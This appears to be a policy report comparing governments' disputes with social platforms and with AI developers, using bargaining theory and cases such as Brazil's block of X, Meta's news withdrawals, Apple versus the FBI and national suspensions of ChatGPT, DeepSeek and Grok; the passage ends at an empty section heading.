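# Where disputes between platforms and governments fail to predict disputes with AI developers

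## What gives a state or a company leverage in a dispute?

Disputes arise when a government wants a technology company to do something, such as delete a post, hand over data or change a product, and the company refuses. For most of the internet's history, these companies were platforms, which are online services, such as social networks, that carry their users' content or connect them. Governments sued platforms, fined them and sometimes blocked them, as Brazil blocked the social network X in 2024. Similar disputes have since broken out with companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a risk to its supply chain after a quarrel over the terms on which the military could use Claude. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) reports that on June 12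 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two of its models, and that the order lasted 18 days.

Governments have had many disputes with platforms and few with AI developers. The platform disputes are a good basis for predicting the AI ones only if platforms and AI developers have similar leverage. Leverage is the ability to make the other side concede because continuing the dispute would harm it more than conceding would.

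### Outside options

Leverage depends less on size than on what each side would still have if they never agreed, which economists call its outside option. *Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) gives the example of an academic economist who is negotiating pay with one university and already has a job offer from another. The first university must at least match that offer or lose the economist.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash gave a rule for where two bargainers should settle. Write G for the joint gain, meaning everything an agreement is worth to the two sides together, c for the company's outside option and s for the state's. Then:

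company's share = c + (G − c − s) / 2

state's share = s + (G − c − s) / 2

Each side gets what it could have had without a deal, and the two split the rest equally. Nash derived this split from a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, including that it wastes nothing and treats identically placed bargainers alike. He proved that only one settlement meets them all, the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. When the sides are dividing something like money, which can pass from one to the other without loss, that product is largest when their gains are equal.

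In an invented case, a government wants to use a developer's model in its tax offices, but the two disagree about the terms. An agreement would be worth 100 to them together. If the talks fail, the company can sell the same capacity elsewhere for 40, while the government has only some old software, worth 10. That leaves 50 to divide. If they split it equally, the company gets 40 + 25 = 65 and the government gets 10 + 25 = 35.

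Suppose a rival developer offers a decent substitute, which raises the government's outside option from 10 to 40. That leaves only 20 to divide, and each side ends up with 50. The company has lost 15, although its model is as good as before and its other customers pay the same. In general, adding one unit to a side's outside option shifts the settlement half a unit in that side's favor. A party can therefore gain by improving its own outside option or by worsening the other side's.

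The Pentagon found a substitute of this kind in early 2026. When it could not reach an agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic's rival OpenAI stepped in with a contract of its own, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). The contract proves that the Pentagon had an alternative, but the formula depends on how good that alternative was, which cannot be determined from the contract's existence.

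Theorists also disagree about which values to use for c and s. In models where the sides trade offers until they agree, and delay hurts them, a fallback matters only if it beats what the party would have got without it, because nobody believes a threat to leave for something worse. In the invented case, if neither side earned anything while the talks continued, they would split the 100 evenly and the company's fallback of 40 would make no difference. The terms would then depend on what each side earns or loses during the dispute. This correction is useful for disputes with technology companies, which can lose revenue every day of a block, long before they give up on a country for good.

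### What the formula leaves out

People respond less to outside options than bargaining theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had volunteers bargain over how to divide a sum. Both sides knew the size of the sum and what each would get if they failed to agree, and the experimenters varied these fallback payoffs at random from round to round. The volunteers adjusted to the changes only about half as much as theory predicts. In the invented case, that would mean the government gains 7 or 8 points from its new supplier instead of 15. Aversion to risk could not explain the gap, but a simple model in which bargainers care about what the other side receives could. Ministers and chief executives may care less about this than laboratory volunteers do, so the figure of one half may not hold for them. Still, the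 result is a reason to expect a new substitute to shift a real settlement by less than theory predicts.

Pride can also shift leverage, and bargainers use it deliberately. *Commitment Tactics* (Muthoo, 2009) analyzes promises that a bargainer can take back only at a loss, and quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on union officials who stir up their members around a wage negotiation. A minister who announces on television that a company will obey does the same. Backing down would then hurt the minister, and the company has to take that into account. If the company's chief executive has also made a public vow, the two may fail to agree even though both would gain from a deal.

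Both sides have more to lose from a concession than the immediate dispute suggests, because it sets a precedent. A company that gives way in one country can expect the other countries where it sells to notice, and a state that gives way has the same worry about the next company. Elections can also make a state less willing to settle, since the politician who makes that decision may win votes from the fight itself and so have a better alternative to settling than the country does.

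Companies can also have unusual aims. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned public sale of shares, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the authority to elect a majority of its board. Such a company may hold to a principle when offered terms that an ordinary company would accept, but its structure doesn't guarantee that it will.

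The formula takes the outside options as given, but a state can try to change them through retaliation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* distinguishes this from normal procurement, in which a buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can shop elsewhere. The supply-chain designation went further, since the Pentagon had previously applied it only to foreign companies and its effects extended beyond the loss of one contract. Suppose the government in the invented case can threaten to wreck the company's other business, so that the company's outside option falls from 40 to 10. The company's share drops from 65 to 50, as it did when the rival appeared, although the government has found nothing better to buy. Such a threat works only if the company believes it, and carrying it out can harm the government, which may lose in court or frighten off other suppliers.

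### Chokepoints

Outside options are worst where everyone has to pass through the same point. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman built a theory of state power on this observation in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They describe a world economy that runs on networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Businesses create the hubs for their own convenience. Each newcomer joins the network that most others already use, which makes it more useful to the next, and eventually leaving becomes impractical.

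Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it had about 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. A bank without SWIFT has very poor alternatives, so whoever can order SWIFT to drop a bank has great leverage over it. Farrell and Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for the ability of a state that controls a hub to cut others off from it. They also describe a "panopticon effect", in which the state lets the traffic through and reads it.

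To control a hub, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it, and laws and agencies at home that let it use that jurisdiction. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies met both conditions for bank messaging. For internet communications, the United States could collect information but had no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other countries.

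Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a position in a network to gain "a bargaining advantage". In bargaining terms, a chokepoint is a place where the other side has almost no outside option, so a substitute can destroy it. Farrell and Newman accept this for ordinary commodities, and do not expect chokepoints to form where many suppliers sell the same thing and buyers need no shared infrastructure.

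They wrote about states that coerce other states. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) applies the idea to government at home, and argues that the second Trump administration uses control over access points to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The article adds that the state and the company are not always opponents, since leading AI companies may welcome government control over access that also keeps out their competitors. Some of the joint gain in a deal between a state and a company can come at the expense of people who have no say in it.

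### The parts of an AI developer

An AI model is a set of files containing its weights, a very large collection of numbers that a computer combines with a user's question to calculate an answer. The developer trains the model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the weights until the answers improve. Running the model requires the files and enough hardware, and anyone who has both can do it.

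The hardware consists of AI chips, processors that specialize in the calculations needed to train and run models. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and Google and Amazon also design their own. The designers depend on a few companies that are very hard to replace. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* names two, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits. The chips run in data centers, large buildings with enough electricity and cooling for thousands of them. The resulting processing capacity is called compute.

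A leading developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, need not own the computing capacity it uses. Anthropic mostly rents its capacity from cloud providers, companies that hire out the computers in their data centers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's three main suppliers. All three also invest in Anthropic, buy from it and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has some protection because it has spent years on software that spreads its work across four makes of chip and several clouds. It has also begun to lease its own data centers, but outside partners find the land and power and manage the buildings.

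These contracts affect how long a developer can hold out in a dispute. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the coming years and owes much of that however little its customers use. Many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In a long interruption, Anthropic would therefore lose income while still owing these bills, so its outside option is weak unless investors are willing to cover the gap.

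Customers seldom receive the weights. They send questions over the internet to servers the developer uses and get answers back. This is called API (application programming interface) access, and the developer can end it at any moment. Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and as The Daily Star points out, nobody can revoke a model that runs on the user's own hardware. The remaining part is the staff, who know how to train the next model, and customers and governments can't download that knowledge.

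A social network has servers, engineers and offices too, but its value lies mainly in its users and their connections. Farrell and Newman give the example of Facebook, which competitors with arguably better products have failed to dislodge because moving is hard for any one person, or even a medium-sized group, unless everyone else moves as well. Copying all of Facebook's software onto new machines would produce an empty website, whereas copying a leading model's weights onto suitable machines would reproduce the model.

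This difference affects both sides' outside options. A government that blocks a social network cuts its citizens off from one another, and no rival service can quickly restore those connections. A firm that loses access to one AI model can switch to another without persuading anyone else to switch. Switching may still be difficult, even if the contract allows it immediately, because firms build their own software around a particular model.

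### Home states and host states

To enforce an order against a company, a state needs a person, an object or a flow of money within its reach. A company has these in different places, so some states can reach parts of it that others cannot. A company's home state is the one where it is based and whose law governs it first. A host state is any other state where it sells its service or keeps staff or equipment.

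| Part | Home state's reach | Host state's reach |
|---|---|---|
| The company and its directors | Direct, through courts and regulators | Through a local subsidiary, if there is one |
| Weights | Through the people who control the files | Only where copies sit on local machines |
| Data centers and chips | Those on its soil | Those on its soil |
| API access | Can order the company to cut off users, at home or abroad | Can block connections from its own territory |
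| Staff | Usually most of them | Local employees |
| Customers | Domestic customers, including the state itself | Local customers and their payments |

Anthropic's home state is the United States. It is a Delaware corporation, has its principal office in San Francisco, and has applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq in New York. The order of June 2026 illustrates how far a home state's power can reach. The Commerce Department used an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the order as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", which included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could in theory keep using the models, but in practice the order amounted to a blanket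 ban. For at least 18 days, then, the US government had the kind of instrument for AI models that Farrell and Newman had found missing for internet communications seven years earlier.

A host state's leverage comes mostly from its market, which Farrell and Newman distinguish from control of a hub. A state with a large market can threaten to close it, and the strength of that threat depends on how much the company earns there. For a small country, that may be very little. The exceptions are states that contain something the company cannot replace. The Netherlands is a modest market for AI services, but it is the home state of ASML. A state in that position can press an intermediary, a third company on which the developer depends, and so reach a developer that has no office on its territory.

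Even a home state has limited leverage over a developer. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) grants that states can regulate markets, control inputs and impose costs, but observes that private firms still decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A state can take a model away from its users with a letter, but it needs the developer's staff to keep working if it wants the next model.

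## What do past disputes between governments and platforms lead us to expect?

Brazil's dispute with the social network X in 2024 is the most complete example of a host state using its leverage against a platform. Between April and October, the dispute escalated from secret court orders to a nationwide block and the seizure of a sister company's money, and it ended when X obeyed.

### Brazil and X

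Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court was leading two inquiries into online content that threatened the country's democratic institutions. In January 2023, supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro had ransacked the court, Congress and the presidential palace while calling for a coup. Moraes issued confidential orders for platforms to suspend accounts that he believed broke the law. In April 2024, X's owner, Elon Musk, said X would stop obeying them. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the accounts at issue in the final dispute had harassed a federal police officer who worked on Moraes's investigations and had published photographs of the officer's family.

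On August 7 Moraes gave X two hours to block several profiles. When X did not, he fined it 50,000 reais (about $8,900) a day. On August 17 X announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations and said that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative in the country.

Closing the office put X in breach of another rule. A foreign company that operates in Brazil must keep a representative there with the power to settle matters and accept court papers. Moraes (2024), quoting a legal commentary in a written vote to the court's panel, wrote that without one, anyone who sues the company has to send the papers abroad through foreign courts, which often makes the lawsuit unworkable. X said that Moraes wanted someone to arrest, as reported in ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*. Both explanations can be true, since a representative gives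 a court a person through whom it can reach a company whose servers and owners are elsewhere.

Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a representative, and X let the deadline pass. On August 30 he ordered the block, which internet providers carried out over the weekend. Carvalho (2024) reported in *Twitter/X ban ratified by Supreme Court of Brazil* that all five judges on the panel had upheld the block, which cut off about 20 million users. To stop people getting around it, Moraes set a fine of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. He had also banned people from downloading VPNs, but soon withdrew that ban.

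One satellite internet provider, Starlink, refused to block X. Starlink belongs to SpaceX, which Musk also controls. Moraes had already frozen Starlink's Brazilian accounts to cover X's unpaid fines, because he considered Starlink and X part of a single economic group. Some legal experts doubted this because SpaceX and X were separate businesses, and Musk pointed out that they had different shareholders. Another justice rejected Starlink's appeal.

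The freeze on Starlink's assets covered bank accounts, cars, real estate, boats and aircraft (Carvalho, 2024, *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil*). Moraes also told the central bank to stop Starlink moving money into or out of the country. Starlink could no longer process payments, and Musk promised its customers free service (The Independent, *Elon Musk’s Starlink finally complies with X ban in Brazil*). Starlink at first informally told Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, that it would not block X until Moraes released its assets. It gave in on September 3, four days after the order, while the freeze was still in force. An Anatel board member told the Associated Press that the regulator could eventually have seized equipment at Starlink's 23 ground stations in Brazil if the company had kept refusing.

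On September 11 Moraes ordered the transfer of 18.35 million reais ($3.3 million) from X and Starlink to the national treasury, and he released their accounts once the banks had paid. Most of the money for X's fines came from Starlink, which had no part in the argument over the profiles. Starlink paid more than 11 million reais and X paid 7.2 million, according to The Free Press Journal's *Brazil*.

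X was still blocked in Brazil when a September update to its app briefly made it reachable again. JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* (2024) reports that the court then told Anatel to act against Cloudflare, Fastly and other companies whose servers relay traffic for many websites. The court also imposed a new fine of 5 million reais a day on X, a hundred times the original one. X blocked nine accounts and, on September 20, reappointed the representative who had resigned in August. It paid the remaining fines, bringing the total to 28.6 million reais. Moraes lifted the block on October 8, after 39 days.

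Observers disagree about what changed Musk's mind. According to Human Rights Watch, Brazilian media attributed the change to the pressure on Starlink. ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* quotes an analyst at the research firm Emarketer who pointed instead to the loss of users and advertising in X's third-largest market. In the first week, though, Carvalho thought Musk seemed willing to bear that loss because the fight raised his profile. The timing weakens the simplest version of the Starlink explanation, since Moraes had released Starlink's accounts a week before X named its representative. But Musk had learned by then that the court would take Starlink's money for X's debts. Within four days, the new fine of 5 million reais a day would have exceeded everything the court had already collected. The block, the fines and the threat to Starlink probably all contributed,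 but nothing on record shows how much each did.

The United States, where X is based, intervened mostly after the dispute was over. In April 2024 a congressional committee subpoenaed X and published dozens of the sealed orders. In July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into what USTR (2025) called Brazil's "attacks on American social media companies", along with five other complaints, on subjects such as ethanol and illegal deforestation. A year later USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. The tariff came 21 months after X had obeyed, too late to help X in the dispute, but it may make other governments more reluctant to block an American platform.

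### Meta's news withdrawals

In Brazil the state cut off the service, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has twice cut off service itself. In February 2021 Australia's parliament was about to pass a law to make Facebook and Google pay publishers for news, with an arbitrator to set the price if they could not agree. Facebook stopped Australians from viewing or sharing news, and in the process took down the pages of some health departments and emergency services. Within a week the government offered amendments that would require it to consider any deals a platform had already made with publishers before applying the law to that platform. Facebook restored the news and signed such deals, so publishers got money and Facebook stayed out of compulsory arbitration.

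Meta tried the same tactic in Canada, where it has led to a stalemate of more than three years. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required Google and Meta to pay for links to journalism. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year until 2029 in return for an exemption. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2023 and was still blocking it in November 2026 (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*).

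Canada now looks more likely than Meta to concede. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) describes a rumored deal, based on one anonymous official, in which Meta would bring news back, receive an exemption and pay nothing under the act. The culture minister has refused to discuss any talks. Meta's head of public policy in Canada told Politico that trade negotiations between Canada and the United States would "very likely" resolve the matter. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) suspects that this comment was itself meant to apply pressure. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Geist (2026) argues that even without a deal, the government has largely given up on making platforms pay and now covers the cost with public money, with roughly 1.5 billion dollars for culture and news in the 2026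 budget.

The stalemate has lasted because it has done little harm to either side. Meta withdrew only news links, so it kept its Canadian users and the advertising they bring, and those users kept their friends and photographs. News publishers have suffered most of the damage, and MediaPolicy.ca notes that many of them have since moved to YouTube and TikTok. In Brazil, by contrast, X lost the whole market at once.

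### Apple and the FBI

Apple's dispute with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) differs from the others because the government was Apple's own. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit.

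Apple refused, arguing that the software could open other iPhones too and that it could not be sure of keeping the software out of the wrong hands. In March, a day before the court hearing, the FBI announced that an outside party had offered another way into the phone. A week later the FBI had the data and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to obey.

The FBI's alternative to an agreement with Apple had improved overnight, so it no longer needed one. Nobody had proposed to block iPhones in the United States, and Apple could hardly have threatened to leave. The FBI had also wanted Apple's engineers to build a tool that did not exist, a kind of demand that the platform disputes had not involved. Moraes, for example, asked X to take accounts down, which any platform can do in minutes.

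### Five expectations

If AI developers are in much the same position as platforms, we would expect five things of developers' disputes with governments, based on past platform disputes.

1. Blocking access to its market is a state's main lever. X ignored a fine of 50,000 reais a day but obeyed within weeks of losing Brazil, although the larger fines and the freeze on Starlink make it impossible to credit the block alone. Few countries are worth as much to X as Brazil, so most have a weaker lever. Most governments that have banned X for good, such as those of China, Iran and North Korea, are authoritarian. Their bans say little about bargaining, because a government that wants a network gone has no terms to offer it.

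2. Deprived users are a company's main lever. When a service disappears, its users may blame the government, and Australia's government gave ground within a week of Facebook's withdrawal. Brazil's court did not, although far more people lost far more. Its judges do not stand for election, and some of X's users found a substitute in Threads or Bluesky. So the lever should work best against politicians who need votes, and over a service that people can't easily replace.

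3. A state's hold on a company depends on the staff, money and affiliates within its reach. X tried to loosen Brazil's hold by removing its staff, and the court found only 7.2 million reais in X's own account. Starlink restored the hold because it had accounts, vehicles and ground stations in the country. In 2021 India used the threat of arrest against employees of Twitter, as X was then called, and of Facebook and WhatsApp, when the companies would not take down posts about farmers' protests. The US law on TikTok reached further still, to the companies that distribute the app and host its data.

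4. A company can leave one country and keep its product intact elsewhere. For 39 days X worked as before outside Brazil, apart from the missing Brazilian users, and Meta's removal of news in Canada changed nothing for a reader in France. This limits what a company loses in a dispute with any one host state. It fails when a state demands a change that applies everywhere. The House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican majority is hostile to Moraes, says that he regularly ordered platforms to take down content worldwide. Apple objected to the FBI's order partly for a similar reason, since the new software could have weakened iPhones in every country.

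5. The home state is usually a protector or an onlooker, and not the main opponent. The United States punished Brazil with a tariff, and Meta hopes that trade talks will rid it of the Canadian law. Apple's dispute is the exception. Against its home state a company cannot use the freedom to leave, because its headquarters and most of its senior staff are there, and it has no stronger government to turn to. Apple's protection came from the courts and from the time that litigation takes, which gave the FBI a chance to find another way in.

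These expectations depend on one another, so an AI developer that differs from a platform in one respect may differ in several. If a company can leave a country with little loss, blocking it there is a weak threat unless the state can seize something the company or its owner cares about. If a company's home state stops protecting it, the company may have nowhere to retreat.

### The disputes that stay private

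Researchers can count only the disputes that became public. When X received orders in August 2024, Moraes also notified Google and Meta, and both blocked the profiles, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *Primeira Turma do STF tem unanimidade para suspensão do X no Brasil* (2024). Because they complied, neither company was blocked or had its accounts frozen, and there was very little news coverage. Moraes ordered X to suspend about 150 profiles over several years, a number known only because the congressional committee published the sealed orders. Human Rights Watch points out that outsiders do not know how many orders he sent to other platforms.

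Public disputes can make companies seem to defeat governments far more often than they do. Suppose governments send companies 100 demands. The companies quietly obey 95, fight the other five in public, and win two of those fights. Someone who follows the news would conclude that companies defeat 40% of government demands, when they defeat 2%.

Public cases can also understate companies' strength, because some of their wins are never recorded. A minister may drop a planned law after a company's private warning, or never propose it because another country's attempt went badly. It is therefore unclear whether the public cases overstate or understate companies' strength overall.

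The disputes that become public are also unusual. Two sides that both foresee the outcome have good reason to settle early and avoid a fight. Those that do fight have often misjudged each other, or one of them has made a public vow, as Musk did in April 2024. A more typical company and chief executive might have obeyed Moraes that August, as Google and Meta did.

The problem is worst for the expectation that the home state will not interfere. Home states have more ways than host states to make demands in secret. The FBI, for example, can demand certain customer records by letter and forbid the company to tell anyone. Apple's dispute with the US government became famous partly because the government applied for a public court order. Similar disputes may have stayed secret, so the shortage of known cases is weak evidence that governments seldom press their own companies.

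The evidence better supports the expectation about staff, money and affiliates. Google and Meta had offices in Brazil and employees whose job was to deal with its government, so they had more within the court's reach than X did, and they obeyed. But they may have obeyed because they objected less to the orders.

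## Does blocking a chatbot work like blocking a social network?

When Brazil blocked X, about 20 million people lost touch with one another on the same weekend. Most chatbot users have no connection with one another, so a block may hurt them less. This difference matters for two of the expectations drawn from platform disputes: that a state's main leverage is the company's loss of a market, and that a company's main leverage is the users who lose the service. Between 2023 and early 2026, five governments suspended chatbots six times, and these cases can be used to test both expectations. China, Russia and North Korea had banned ChatGPT earlier, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), but those bans, like the permanent bans on X, provide little evidence about bargaining.

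### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy (2024) restates its objections, including that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13. The most far-reaching objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. The authority relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets a regulator limit or ban the processing of personal data.

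OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so Italian internet providers did not have to. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so OpenAI could obey the Garante's order to stop processing their data only by turning Italians away. It also told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, and other European regulators could have copied Italy's order.

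In April the Garante offered to suspend the restriction if OpenAI completed a list of steps by the end of the month (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). ChatGPT returned on April 28, after 27 days. OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, given Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training, and started asking users to confirm their age.

The investigation continued after the four-week block ended, but the three-year legal case changed less at OpenAI than the block had. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public awareness campaign. A Rome court suspended this decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court ruled this way because Italy had no right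 to judge the company, not because it found OpenAI innocent. The article calls the fine the only one anyone had imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative AI service.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante issued a second order on January 30, 2025, against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose chatbot had just become popular around the world. This time the company did not cooperate. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU privacy law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. The Garante judged this reply wholly insufficient and imposed its order the same day. It found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores but that the website still worked. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation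 on the processing* notes that this restriction was definitive, whereas the one on ChatGPT had been provisional.

South Korea had much more success against the same company, DeepSeek. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, suspended new downloads on February 15, 2025, after DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected some Korean rules. Apple and Google removed the app from their Korean stores. People who already had it could keep using it, as The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns* (2025) reports, and the website stayed open to everyone.

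The commission investigated during the pause and found that DeepSeek had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also passed the text of users' prompts to a Chinese firm, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* reports that DeepSeek told the commission it had stopped passing on prompts from April 10. On April 28, DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and accepted part of the commission's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Downloads resumed that day, after a 72-day pause.

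One explanation for the difference is that DeepSeek wanted Korean users but, by its own account, not Italian ones, so losing access to Italy would have mattered little to it. But South Korea also asked for less than Italy did. It left existing users alone and made clear how DeepSeek could return, so the two cases can't separate the effect of the company's interest in the market from that of the softer approach.

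### Grok in Southeast Asia

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into X. Around the start of 2026, people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. On January 10, Indonesia became the first country to block it, and Malaysia followed a day later. Trajano (2026) argues in *Grok* that religious conservatism does not explain these blocks, since other conservative societies did not act. These governments had blocked websites before, over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, and could use the same laws and procedures again.

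Indonesia blocked Grok under a 2020 ministerial regulation. Article 9 requires private operators of electronic systems to keep their systems from containing, facilitating or spreading prohibited information (Ashri 2026, *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm ”Deepfake” di Indonesia*). The ministry began restoring access on February 1, after X sent a letter with plans for technical safeguards, limits on some features and stricter internal policies. According to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the ministry promised to verify these measures continuously and to block Grok again if it found violations.

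Malaysia's regulator had written to X and xAI on January 3 and 8, citing Section 233 of the country's communications act, which covers obscene content. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report bad images, but the regulator wanted the tool changed. It lifted the block on January 23, two days after a meeting at which X's representatives said the safeguards were in place. SoyaCincau's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026) reports that the regulator acted on what they said and on "initial confirmations".

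The Philippines, which treated the images as cybercrime and child sexual exploitation, had the shortest ban, from January 16 to 21. Its cybercrime agency first announced that Grok would "no longer allow any content manipulation", as quoted in Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) describes smaller changes: tighter limits on requests about real people and stricter moderation. Officials said they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied, but their conclusion that xAI had dealt with the misuse rested on information from xAI.

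| Suspension | Legal basis | Technical means | Length | What the company conceded | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT (2023) | GDPR, provisional limit on data processing | OpenAI turned away users in Italy | 27 days | Privacy notice, a way to object to training, age question | The Garante kept investigating; a court annulled its later fine |
| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | GDPR, definitive limit on data processing | App gone from stores; website still open on the day of the order | No end date | Nothing on data; DeepSeek denied that the law applied | The Garante checked the stores and the website |
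| South Korea, DeepSeek (2025) | Personal Information Protection Act | App gone from stores; website and existing users unaffected | 72 days | New privacy policy, end to passing on prompts, part of the recommendations | The privacy commission investigated before downloads resumed |
| Indonesia, Grok (2026) | Ministerial Regulation 5/2020, Article 9 | Ministry cut access, incompletely at first | 22 days | Written plan for safeguards | The ministry promised to verify after restoring access |
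| Malaysia, Grok (2026) | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, Section 233 | Internet providers blocked Grok's app and website, but not X | 12 days | Assurance that safeguards were in place | The regulator accepted initial confirmations and promised monitoring |
| Philippines, Grok (2026) | Laws on cybercrime and child sexual exploitation | Telecoms regulator blocked access within 24 hours | 5 days | Tighter limits on images of real people | Several agencies, using information from xAI |

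### What Italian programmers lost

Economists have measured the effect on users in detail for only one suspension, Italy's first. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which records the time and username for every change. They compared how Italian programmers' activity changed after the ban with how it changed in neighboring countries without one. If both groups' activity would have changed by the same amount without the ban, the difference is the effect of losing ChatGPT.

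*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) first appeared while the ban was still in force. It followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered. The study measured output by whether a programmer published a finished version of some software that day. Among users who named an employer or other organization in their profile, the daily chance of publishing one was normally about 2.4%, and the ban cut it by 1.2 percentage points. There was no significant drop in broader measures of these users' activity, or in any measure for users who named no organization.

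Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a 2024 version that covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and counts any productive action on GitHub over the four working days before and after the ban. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue, meaning to settle a reported bug or request. Less experienced programmers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely than usual to record some output in the two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed.

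That increase is surprising, and it was only marginally significant on two of the three measures of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing beginners down, though they can't rule out that it simply distracted them. Easter fell a week after the ban, so to check whether the holiday explained the pattern, they repeated the analysis for the week before the ban and for the run-up to Easter in 2022. They found nothing similar in either period.

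Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The estimates therefore range from no overall change to a loss of a little under a tenth, except for the halving of a rare event reported in a paper that its authors have since superseded. All of them concern a product that was four months old when the ban began, so few firms could have come to depend on it.

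Some Italians looked for a way around the ban. In the 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, actual searches were 52 points higher than that estimate on Google's 100-point scale. The difference faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entrances to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. These figures cover everyone online in Italy, and a search for a VPN doesn't prove that the person got back into ChatGPT.

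Circumvention also complicates the estimates of lost output. The study compared Italian programmers with foreign ones who still had ChatGPT. If some of the Italians kept using it too, the effect on those who lost access would be larger than the study measured.

### Friends and habits

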